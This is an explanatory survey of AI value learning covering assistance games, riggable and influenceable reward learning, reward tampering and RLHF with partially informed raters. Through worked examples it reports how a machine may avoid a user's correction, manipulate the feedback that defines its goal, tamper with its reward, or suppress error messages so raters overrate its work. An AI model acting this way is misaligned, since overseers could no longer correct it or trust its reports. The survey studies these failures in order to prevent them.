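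In this example, the result depends heavily on the Boltzmann model. Someone who reads that one setting is better could choose it every time, however small the difference, and would then gain nothing from a shorter document. An assistant built on the wrong model of the person might therefore withhold information for no benefit.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this behaviour deception, because people who know the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. Users of real assistants seldom know the policy. A person who sees the shortened list of versions may reasonably assume it is complete and base a later decision on that assumption.

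### People who don't follow the solution

The main objection to assistance games is that the solution includes a policy for the person, which the designer can't install. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that programming both players is "clearly infeasible". In a podcast interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell says that human policies depend on biology, training and upbringing, and that people can't foresee every situation in which a machine will need to know what they want.

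He replies that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. Even the best possible pair of policies may leave the robot uncertain about something important. If so, interpreting the same behaviour more cleverly won't remove the uncertainty, and the designer needs to arrange more interaction before deploying the robot. This use of the theory doesn't require real people to follow the optimal policy, since that policy only sets an upper limit on what they could communicate.

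People sometimes adapt in the direction the theory predicts. Hadfield-Menell mentions users who avoid clicking on something so that a recommender system won't show them more of it. But a tendency to adapt falls well short of an equilibrium. In the demonstrations that Milli and Dragan studied, even people with a financial incentive to teach didn't reliably teach as the models predict.

Another reply is to choose solutions that still work when the person departs from them. Suppose a person steers through a practice maze before a robot enters a similar one. They could do their best and let the robot imitate them, or they could ignore the maze and use left and right turns as a binary code for everything they want. The code can convey far more, but if the robot decodes it wrongly, it may behave arbitrarily badly. Hadfield-Menell finds the same trade-off when the person is still learning which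 of several options they like. A code for their experiences can let the team learn as fast as possible, but the team can perform arbitrarily badly if the robot's reading doesn't match the person's code. Cooking is safer because the person's actions also have to make the meal, which limits how arbitrary a code can be.

The players might also learn to coordinate rather than agree on policies beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, each updating their own policy. Over time, the pair is guaranteed to earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. One part of the bound grows with the number of times the policies switch, and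 another with the assistant's difficulty in following a moving target. The guarantee still requires the person to follow a learning algorithm.

In practice, designers answer the objection by fitting the human model to data, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. This makes the assistant useful to people who have never heard of the theory, but it brings back the original difficulty, because the data come from people who were working alone or with a different assistant.

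Even with a perfect model of the person's behaviour, somebody still has to decide which of their wants belong in the shared reward. The stroke patient acts as if to minimise error and effort, −(a + h − 4)² − h². If the team maximised that, the robot would supply all 4 units of help and the patient would do nothing. If the shared reward is recovery instead, the patient no longer acts as the teammate the game assumes. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell describes a similar choice. θ could stand for what is good for a person overall, but its connection to their behaviour may then be extremely complicated. Behaviour is a better guide to how they feel from day to day, but if θ stands for that, it is wrong to assume that θ never changes.

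## When the machine can sway what it learns about its goal

In the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, nothing the machine does can change θ, the reward that only the person knows. Many other machines use a rule to turn what people say or do into a goal, and act on that goal while still learning it. If such a machine's actions affect what people say or do, they also affect which goal it learns. This makes the learning process influenceable, and a machine that plans ahead may gain by avoiding corrections or by bringing about the answers that give it the easiest goal to satisfy.

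### A delivery robot that avoids its user

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, describes a simple case in *IRL and VOI* (VOI stands for "value of information"), a post on Arbital. A robot has to deliver a parcel. It assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting the parcel at home and 40% to the user wanting it at the office. Delivering to the right place earns a reward of 1, and delivering to the wrong place earns 0. The robot pursues whichever reward function best explains what it has seen so far, so it sets off for the user's home. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot heading for the wrong place, they will say so and the robot will change course.

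A correction would send the robot to the office, which is worth nothing under its current goal. Passing the restaurant is therefore worth 0.6, because there is a 60% chance that the user won't object, while avoiding it is worth 1. The robot would accept a detour that reduced the value by up to 0.4 to escape correction. Averaging the two possible goals reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. A delivery home is then worth 0.6 and a delivery to the office 0.4, so avoiding the restaurant is worth 0.6 and passing it is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

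Other quick fixes also have problems. A robot that ignores what the user says will deliver to the house even if they object, and it still has a reason to avoid anyone who might switch it off. A robot that plans as if its goal will never change has no reason to avoid the user, but also none to consult them. In some situations, it could go round in circles forever as its goal keeps changing.

Christiano offers two solutions. One is for the robot to learn people's preferences about its methods as well as about the outcome. We can easily predict that the user would say no if asked whether the robot should avoid them to escape correction, and the robot can learn this preference the same way it learns where parcels should go. The user has no fundamental interest in how the robot makes decisions, so such preferences work more like standing instructions.

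The other solution is to give the robot a fixed, indirect definition of its goal. The robot maximises the reward it should expect given everything it will have observed by the end. The parcel's correct destination is then an ordinary fact that the robot doesn't know. Passing the restaurant is now worth 1, because the robot will end up delivering to the right place, and avoiding it is worth 0.6. The robot would accept a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.4 to meet the user. The definition must include future observations, because one based only on past observations would give the original algorithm again.

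Christiano finds the fixed definition more attractive, but a real machine usually can't calculate all the probabilities it requires. Preferences about process are less principled but much easier to use when memory is limited and reasoning is approximate. With both options available, he doesn't consider the problem a serious obstacle. The fixed definition still needs a rule for turning observations into beliefs about the goal, and researchers soon disagreed about whether a machine could exploit that rule.

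### Predicting with one model and interpreting with another

Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that both IRL and assistance games give machines a reason to manipulate people. The human model in an assistance game specifies little more than that the person knows the reward and pursues it. According to Armstrong, a machine that could predict and manipulate people might therefore force someone to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward was easiest to maximise. Jessica Taylor and Christiano disagreed in the comments.

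Taylor replied with an example. A robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. If they do, a dose is worth 5 to them, and if they don't, it is worth −5. Having no heroin is worth 0 either way. After the robot has decided whether to give a dose, the person says whether they like heroin, and the robot's human model assumes that their answer is right 80% of the time. If the robot gives the dose, it expects the following:

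| The person's answer | Probability | Chance they like heroin, given the answer | Value of having given the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| They like it | 44% | 73% | 2.27 |
| They don't like it | 56% | 14% | −3.57 |
| Average | – | 40% | −1 |

Giving the dose is worth −1, so the robot doesn't give it. It would also learn just as much from the person's answer without the dose.

The result changes if the robot predicts the person's answer with a second model but still interprets it with the first. The second model correctly predicts that anyone who receives heroin will say they like it. The robot is then certain of a favourable answer, so giving heroin scores about 2.3 and the robot gives it. It would do the same whenever the second model put the chance of a favourable answer above 61%. Taylor offered this two-model machine as a reconstruction of Armstrong's argument, and objected that nobody she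 knew of had proposed building one.

Christiano gave a more general reason why ordinary Bayesian learning avoids the problem. A Bayesian learner can't expect any plan to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, because the average of the beliefs it might hold tomorrow equals the belief it holds today. Mathematicians call such a sequence of beliefs a martingale. In the table, for example, the two possible answers leave the average belief at 40%. If the robot knows that heroin will make the person praise heroin, it won't treat the praise as evidence. If it doesn't know this, it has no reason to give heroin to elicit praise. Christiano wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior". He could see only two ways for the behaviour to arise, and he didn't expect anyone to try either. Designers could specify directly how the machine should update its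 goal from observations, or they could use a model in which people's preferences depend on the machine's actions.

Armstrong rejected the reconstruction and argued that one model is enough, if that model treats people as perfectly rational. People will seek out heroin if they have been forced to take it, but not otherwise. A single reward fits both facts if people like heroin once someone has forced it on them. The same model implies that a person who reports perfect happiness at gunpoint enjoys the threat. The machine would treat these as existing preferences that it had merely discovered.

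This reply shows that a consistent machine can be badly wrong about people, but not that it would force heroin on anyone. The person's behaviour shows that they prefer more heroin to none after a forced dose, and no heroin to some if they haven't been forced. They never choose between being forced and being left alone, so adding or subtracting 100 points from every outcome that follows a forced dose would not change their predicted behaviour. The machine's decision therefore depends on its initial assumptions about constants like this one.

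Armstrong's later post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* makes the same point about constants more formally. The machine's first action can be manipulative, and the person then pursues one reward if manipulated and another if not. The machine can combine the two into a single reward that depends on the whole history, and under that description it is only learning. But its first action determines which reward the person pursues, so it has an incentive to pick the one that is easier to maximise. Armstrong considers setting the constants so that neither looks easier, but the machine has no natural way to tell which rewards are compounds that need this adjustment.

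### Three ways to misread a person

A few months before this exchange, participants in a colloquium at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, looked for cases in which assistance games fail. The machine in their examples can predict people correctly, but it chooses its actions and updates its beliefs as if people were playing the game perfectly. The examples help distinguish the problems caused by mixing two models from those that a single bad model can cause.

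In one example, a robot builds a house, and a person then approves it or has it torn down. Four out of five houses have no flaws, and the robot can either leave any flaws visible or hide them completely. A rejected house earns 0, and an approved house earns 10 if the robot built it to leave any flaws visible. The robot is unsure what the person thinks of manipulation. An approved house built to hide any flaws earns −100 if the person hates manipulation and 11 if they love it.

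Building honestly earns 8 on average, because the person rejects one house in five. The robot knows that the person will always approve a house built to hide its flaws. But it interprets the approval as the choice of a perfect player, who would have rejected the house if they hated manipulation. The robot therefore expects the approval to prove that the person loves manipulation, which makes the house worth 11. It hides the flaws, and the person's approval seems to confirm that it was right.

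This failure depends on mixing two models. If the robot considers both attitudes equally likely and also uses the perfect player to predict the person, it expects half of the manipulative houses to be torn down. Hiding flaws would then earn 5.5 on average, so the robot builds honestly. It would hide flaws only if it were already more than 73% sure that the person loved manipulation.

In the colloquium's example of circular preferences, a person offered two items at a time picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, they pick A one time in six, B one time in three and C half the time. The robot knows that A is worth 0, but it doesn't know whether B is worth 10 and C 5, or the reverse. It loses a point if it shows all three items. The robot shows only B and C, the person picks B, and the robot concludes that B is worth 10. If it had shown all three, the person's most likely pick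 would have been C, which supports the conclusion that C is worth 10.

Here a robot with a single model makes the same mistake. It predicts that a rational person will pick the better of B and C, which is worth 10, so showing A as well would only lose a point. It therefore asks the question that produces a misleading answer, even though it isn't trying to influence the answer.

A single model is also enough in the remaining example, where a person wants to solve a puzzle but can't without a hint. In the robot's model, the person could solve it unaided if they wanted to. When they give up, the robot concludes that they weren't interested. If giving a hint has any downside, the robot never gives one, so it never finds out that the person only needed a hint.

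### Riggable and influenceable learning

The 2016 argument was hard to settle partly because the participants had no agreed definition of a learning process that a machine can manipulate. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, supply two. They treat a learning process as any rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R once the machine has a complete history h of its actions and observations. The machine then looks for the policy π that maximises

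Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R(h),

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over reward functions. As in Christiano's fixed definition, the goal depends on everything the machine will have observed by the end. The formula allows any rule for P(R | h), however, including rules that no Bayesian would use.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the machine can discover but not change. In symbols,

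P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where μ is a possible environment and the sum runs over all of them. The history tells the machine which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward.

The second property is weaker. A learning process is unriggable if, at every point in the history, the machine's policy does not affect the reward function it will end up with on average. Otherwise, the process is riggable.

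Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking earns 10 if banking is the goal, and medicine earns only 1 if medicine is the goal. The rule for learning is always the same, but its classification depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Learning process |
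|---|---|---|
| Both will give the same answer, which is equally likely to be either career | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Can change the answer but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Determines the answer | Riggable |

In the middle case, the parents may disagree. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child becomes certain that banking is right if it asks the mother, or that medicine is right if it asks the father. No fact about the family could make both conclusions right, so the process is influenceable. But the child can't use this to get the easier goal, because the mother and father are equally likely to recommend banking.

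Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process leads to the same best policy as some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of environments. The matching process can be rather artificial. In the example of the child with independent parents, if both parents would recommend banking, the correct reward under the matching process is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

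An unriggable process can also allow manipulation that its designers would not want. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win for its own side. Before the toss, the machine can swap the goals, so that it earns its point if its opponent wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

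### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead a machine to do something that is worse than an alternative by every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother loses a point whichever career is right. If banking is the goal, asking the mother earns 9 and asking the father earns 10. If medicine is the goal, asking the mother earns 0 and asking the father earns 1. Asking the father is better in both cases. The child asks the mother anyway, because her answer makes banking the goal and earns 9, while the father's answer would make medicine the goal and earn only 1.

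Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Not every riggable process leads to such a loss, but replacing the reward functions can always make the best policy accept one, without changing the structure of the process.

They also trained simulated robots by trial and error on a small grid version of the problem. The robot can collect money, which earns 10 if banking is the goal, or a stethoscope, which earns 1 if medicine is the goal. Each turn costs 0.1. The first parent the robot visits settles the goal, and if it visits neither, the rule gives each career half the weight. For comparison, a second robot pursued whatever the mother would say if it went to her. The researchers treated this as the correct goal and scored both robots by it:

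| What the robot expects | What the standard robot does | Score by its own rule | Score by the correct goal | Comparison robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
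| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot already knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her, because the rule counts only answers the robot has heard. In the second row, it knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it asks neither. Like the delivery robot, it avoids a correction it foresees, even though its goal takes future observations into account. The rule for interpreting answers leaves out what the robot can predict, and the robot exploits the difference between the rule and its own predictions, as in Taylor's two-model example.

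### Who was right in 2016

The definitions make it easier to judge the earlier dispute. Christiano's test requires that beliefs about the goal stay the same on average whatever the machine does, which is the unriggable property. Armstrong objected that this wasn't enough, because a machine could pass the test by forcing a person to answer at random. He was right, and the chess example is a problem of the same kind. But Christiano had also stated a stronger condition, that people's preferences must not depend on the machine's actions. Together with a single model for both prediction and interpretation, this condition makes the process uninfluenceable and rules out forcing random answers.

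Taylor and Christiano were also right about assistance games as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define them. In these games, the reward is fixed from the start, and the machine uses the person's policy both to predict and to interpret what the person does. Armstrong's original claim that such a machine would force people to confirm an easy goal is true only if the machine departs from this design or has a seriously mistaken model of the person.

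Armstrong was closer to right than Christiano about which machines people would build. He replied to Christiano that most proposals for learning values let the machine affect the preferences it is learning. Christiano doubted that designers would directly specify how a machine should update its goal. But a chatbot trained on its users' ratings has essentially this design, because a fixed rule treats the ratings as the goal and the chatbot learns by trial and error what raises them.

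Armstrong and Christiano came closer to agreement on the human model. Christiano accepted that specifying how behaviour depends on preferences is very difficult, and thought Armstrong should aim his criticism there. This may be the more serious problem, since neither formal property requires the human model to be true. A machine that models people as perfectly rational can be uninfluenceable and still conclude that someone enjoys being threatened with a gun. A designer who checked only whether the machine could rig its learning process would miss this error.

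### Putting the goal out of reach

A machine can't influence evidence that already exists. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, another post from 2016, Armstrong suggests that a machine could learn what a person wanted from their behaviour over the past year. But it may still need to ask the person which of their habits they endorse and which they regard as biases, and its choice of questions can influence the answers.

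Armstrong and colleagues propose a more general method. If a machine is told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what the envelope says. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will say in an hour, the machine can write its own reward. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have said in an hour if nobody had switched the machine on, the machine can still write a message, but that message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

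The same idea makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the machine pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy. The comparison robot in the grid experiment works this way, with a default of going straight to the mother. That choice of default is why the robot's goal depends on the mother's opinion and not the father's.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this method with several others. They call it feedback tampering when a machine influences how people train or update its reward function. In their example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area but have mistakenly given it a reward function that favours rocks. If the robot visits its user, the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also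 step on two squares that switch the reward for each rock or diamond between −1 and +1.

How the robot behaves depends on what it maximises:

- A standard reinforcement learner maximises the reward it will actually receive. It sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- A robot that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that this function may change, leaves the special squares alone but avoids the user. It has the same incentive as the delivery robot.
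- If the robot judges the future in the same way but plans as if its reward function will never change, it neither avoids the user nor tampers with the squares. It also doesn't prepare for a new goal, and may get into a position from which that goal is out of reach.
- A robot that treats the user's correction as evidence about a fixed, intended reward goes to the user as soon as it can. Assistance games take this approach.
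- A counterfactual robot whose default policy is to visit the user works out what the user would have said, and collects diamonds.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed treating rewards as evidence about a goal instead of as the goal itself. Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. Their design also restricts the machine's actions so that it has no incentive to wirehead.

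Preventing the machine from influencing its goal can also make the goal harder for people to change. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while the machine is running to be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle much in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. A counterfactual machine may also ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the machine learn by an uninfluenceable process but plan as if nobody will ever change that process. It then has no reason to stop its designers from replacing the process if something goes wrong.

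An uninfluenceable machine still has an incentive to gather information. This is usually helpful, as when the delivery robot goes to find its user, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a machine might also interrogate someone by force to learn their preferences faster. The definition of uninfluenceable doesn't rule this out. The machine would need to know that people object to such treatment, which is the kind of preference about process that Christiano proposed teaching it.

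A machine that treats feedback as evidence also needs a formula for how feedback depends on what people want and on what the machine has done to them. The designer has to supply this formula, because nobody observes θ directly and so the machine can't learn it from data in the usual way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving it from the assumption that people are at least roughly rational, for example with the Boltzmann rule. But as Everitt and colleagues note, the answers of someone the machine has manipulated may not fit that rule. The counterfactual method replaces the formula with a prediction of what people would have said under the default policy. The machine can learn to predict this by watching how people give feedback, as long as they would give it in the same way under the default.

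## What influenced behaviour can reveal about preferences

A designer might hope to learn the formula that links behaviour to wants simply by collecting more behaviour. Suppose a robot has watched the stroke patient at every level of help, a, and knows the whole response function, h = 2 − a/2. Several very different patients would behave in exactly this way:

| What the patient wants | How the patient chooses an effort | Best help, from 0 to 4 units |
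|---|---|---|
| Small errors and little effort | Always picks the best effort | 4 |
| To reach the target with little help | Makes half the effort that would be best | 0.8 |
| Large errors and a lot of effort | Always picks the worst effort | 0 |
| Nothing in particular | Follows the rule out of habit | Any |

The robot would predict all four patients' behaviour perfectly, but they would need opposite treatments to get what they want. Even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't reveal the patient's reward, so the reward is not identifiable.

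### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. Behaviour reveals only p(R) = π, where π here is the person's policy. One possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Paired with that planner, every reward produces the observed policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

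Some ambiguity in IRL is harmless. Adding 10 points to every outcome, or doubling every reward, doesn't change which policy is best. An algorithm can resolve other ambiguities by watching a rational person in many environments. Ambiguity about how to split behaviour into a planner and a reward is worse, because observing the person in more environments doesn't resolve it and the candidate rewards disagree about what to do. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best possible score. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward that fits the data is at least half the worst regret any policy could have under any reward.

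Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and construct several pairs that do well on this measure:

- A planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
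- A planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the reward above.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, so no program for a pair can be much shorter than the program for the policy itself. These three pairs each add only a few lines to that program. They are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be, but none of them gives useful information about what the person wants.

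A sensible account of someone's wants and biases probably takes a longer program. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number raises the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account needs a longer program. But simplicity would fail to identify that account even if they were wrong, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits equally well and is almost exactly as simple. The patient who wants large errors and always picks the worst effort is an example.

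They conclude that a machine needs beliefs that it can't get from observation, about what people want or how they go wrong. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### A complete record of a person

Christiano had made a similar point in an Arbital post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers even this version of the problem wide open. The table would include the person's reaction to every machine they might meet, so it would contain everything a designer could want to know about H. Learning how people respond therefore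 doesn't solve the problem of learning what they want.

He argues from the purpose of IRL. A perfectly accurate model of an expert only lets a machine imitate the expert. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes, and this comes from the error model, which he calls "the main affair". But a designer can't use accuracy, the usual test of a model, to check whether the model has separated wants from errors correctly.

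Christiano accepts that a crude model of errors can be enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

### How far modest assumptions go

A machine that infers preferences from behaviour can start with some assumptions about the person. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two that seem safe. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. The second is either that the person is close to rational or that the machine already knows what they want in some of the tasks. Under these assumptions, a neural network learns how the person plans, and the algorithm then looks for rewards that would lead someone who plans this way to behave as observed.

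The test used 12 simulated people moving around small grids with rewards and penalties on a few squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and some misjudged risks, and half of them also made random errors. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn by planning with the rewards it had inferred:

| What the algorithm assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
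| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| The planner is unknown, but some rewards are known | 90% |
| The planner is unknown, but close to rational | 86% |
| Nothing about the planner or the rewards | 3% |

The algorithm in the last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. It predicted what people would do in new grids better than any other method (for the perfectly rational person, it was right 72% of the time, against 64% for the next best method), but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

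The learned planners had a drawback too, because a neural network only approximates planning. With a perfectly rational person, an exact planning calculation that assumed rationality scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation also did better with every biased person who made no random errors, but it did much worse with some error-prone people, scoring as low as 9%. Learning was most useful for people who were both biased and error-prone. With someone who was error-prone and didn't foresee temptation, the algorithm given some of the rewards scored 98%, compared with 77% under the Boltzmann assumption.

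These results support the reply to a degree. Weak assumptions can make it possible to infer preferences despite the theorem, at least for simulated people in simple tasks. But real people may have different biases in different tasks, and "close to rational" is itself a normative assumption. If that assumption is false in some area of life, no amount of data from that area will reveal the error.

A less ambitious approach keeps the Boltzmann model and fits only β, which measures how consistently people pick the better option. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) first asked people to pursue a reward the researchers had chosen, and estimated β from how well they did. Using this estimate improved later inferences even when people had systematic biases. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. For example,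 suppose a robot doesn't know which of two options is better by one point, and the person picks the worse one by mistake. The robot then puts the odds in favour of the wrong answer at 2.7 to 1 if it assumes β = 1, but at 148 to 1 if it assumes β = 5.

### Wants, beliefs and presentation

So far, the person's behaviour has had two hidden causes, wants and mistakes. A machine that interacts with the person also influences what they do. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a robot that opens doors for someone in a maze. The person's route depends on which doors the robot has opened, so a detour may be no evidence of where they wanted to go.

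A door is easy to see. Influence over what people believe or notice is harder to detect. Suppose a travel assistant offers a user a train or a flight, and lists the train first. The user picks the train 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of the odds of picking the train is then 1, and it could be the sum of three parts:

log(P(train)/P(flight)) = w + b + f.

Here w is how much the user likes trains for their own sake, b is the effect of what they believe about journey times, and f is the effect of seeing the train first. The data determine only the total of the three. A user who loves trains, one who wrongly thinks the train is faster, and one who picks whatever is at the top of the list can all have a total of 1. If the assistant always presents the options in the same way, more bookings won't help distinguish these users.

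### Raters who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, people can be wrong about what happened before anyone tries to mislead them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who see only part of an assistant's work, such as a log of its commands. A rater who sees observation o has a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of events s, and judges o by the average value of the possible sequences, weighted by this belief. Standard RLHF treats this judgement as if it were about the actual s, so it trains the assistant to do whatever looks best to the rater.

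In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a piece of software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −4, and not trying 0, and that suppressing messages subtracts a further 1 because it makes later repairs harder. Half of all attempts fail. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The rater assumes every success is a normal one.

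| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and suppresses messages | 0 | 2.75 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide its errors unless the rater thought that a log with no error messages hid a failure more than 80% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better than it would under the best policy because it makes the rater overestimate its work by more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating its work. For instance, it might fill the log with details the user would rather not read, because a suspicious rater takes a short log as a sign that it did nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that if each log depends only on what happened, and the policies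 that look best are not the ones that are best, a policy trained in this way must have at least one of the two faults.

The designer can do better by including the rater's beliefs in the human model. Even then, ratings can't distinguish between two accounts of the rater's values if, for every log the rater might see, the difference between the accounts averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed messages, and the rater considers both equally likely. A rating of 5 then shows only that the two outcomes are worth 5 on average. Success without suppression could be worth 6 and success with it 4, or they could be worth −10 and 20. A machine that settled on the second pair would suppress messages every time, even though its model of the rater was correct.

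In symbols, Lang and colleagues write the beliefs as a matrix **B** and let **Γ** be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a total for each sequence of events. Ratings then determine the value of every sequence, up to a constant, exactly when

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}.

The left-hand side contains every pattern of totals that some reward could produce (im **Γ**) and that the rater's beliefs would average out to zero (ker **B**). The condition holds when the only such pattern is zero everywhere. A small error in the designer's estimate of **B** then causes only a small error in the inferred values.

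Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases with simulated raters. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. With the correct beliefs built in, the method found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the ratings left the values ambiguous. In the fourth case, similar ambiguity led to the wrong policy.

The theory holds the rater's beliefs fixed while the assistant's policy changes. Raters who discover that an assistant hides errors will read its next silent log differently, so **B** depends on the policy just as the patient's effort does. Lang and colleagues also leave out assistants that tell raters directly how well the work went, and such assistants can change what raters believe as well as what they see.

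### Crediting people with what they thought they saw

People don't hold probabilities over every line of a log, and no designer could write them all down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with a list of features the rater cares about, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. The true value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. The rating is the same sum, but over the features the rater believes are present.

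Suppose a reviewer rates two working programs, both of which have a security flaw, and misses the flaw in the first:

| Program | What is really there | What the reviewer believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Works, has a flaw | Works | 2 |
| Second | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −3 |

The first rating shows that a working program is worth 2. On its own, it gives no information about flaws, so a learner could fit it while rewarding them. The second rating shows that a flaw is worth −5. The learner can then work out that the first program is worth −3, although the reviewer gave it 2. If the learner had assumed that the reviewer saw both flaws, the two ratings would have contradicted each other.

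Lang and Forré prove when this works in general. If the designer knows the rater's beliefs, they can recover the rater's values when the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed they saw in the rated examples. If the rater could have any combination of likes and dislikes, this condition is also necessary. In practice, raters can make many mistakes as long as they sometimes recognise each thing that matters, because the designer can't learn from ratings how much they value something they never notice.

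The method depends on knowing both what the reviewer believed about each program and what was actually true of it. Lang and Forré show that the designer can use a more flexible belief model in place of the exact one, provided it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the exact model allows, and the ratings still determine a single answer. A more flexible model tends to leave more ambiguity, so the designer can't just make it as flexible as possible. Lang and Forré suggest building the model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

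### Influence as an experiment

The machine's influence makes preferences hard to infer mainly when that influence stays constant. A machine that varies what it does can observe how people's choices change. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) treats the machine as designing the environments in which the person acts, so it can choose its policies to learn about the reward. The robot in the maze, for example, can open both doors and see which way the person goes.

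The travel assistant can similarly list the flight first for half of its users, chosen at random. Suppose these users pick the train only 50% of the time, so the logarithm of the odds falls from 1 to 0. If first place helps the flight as much as it helped the train, then f = 0.5 and w + b = 0.5. To separate w from b, the assistant can show accurate journey times. If the times are equal and users trust them, b becomes 0 and any remaining preference is w. Each step tests one cause by changing it, and the last also leaves users better informed.

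*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that such experiments are sometimes necessary. In its model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed probability of success that the user doesn't know. The user learns from the results and tends to return to options that seem to work. An observer sees the choices but not the results, and tries to tell whether the user perceives the results correctly.

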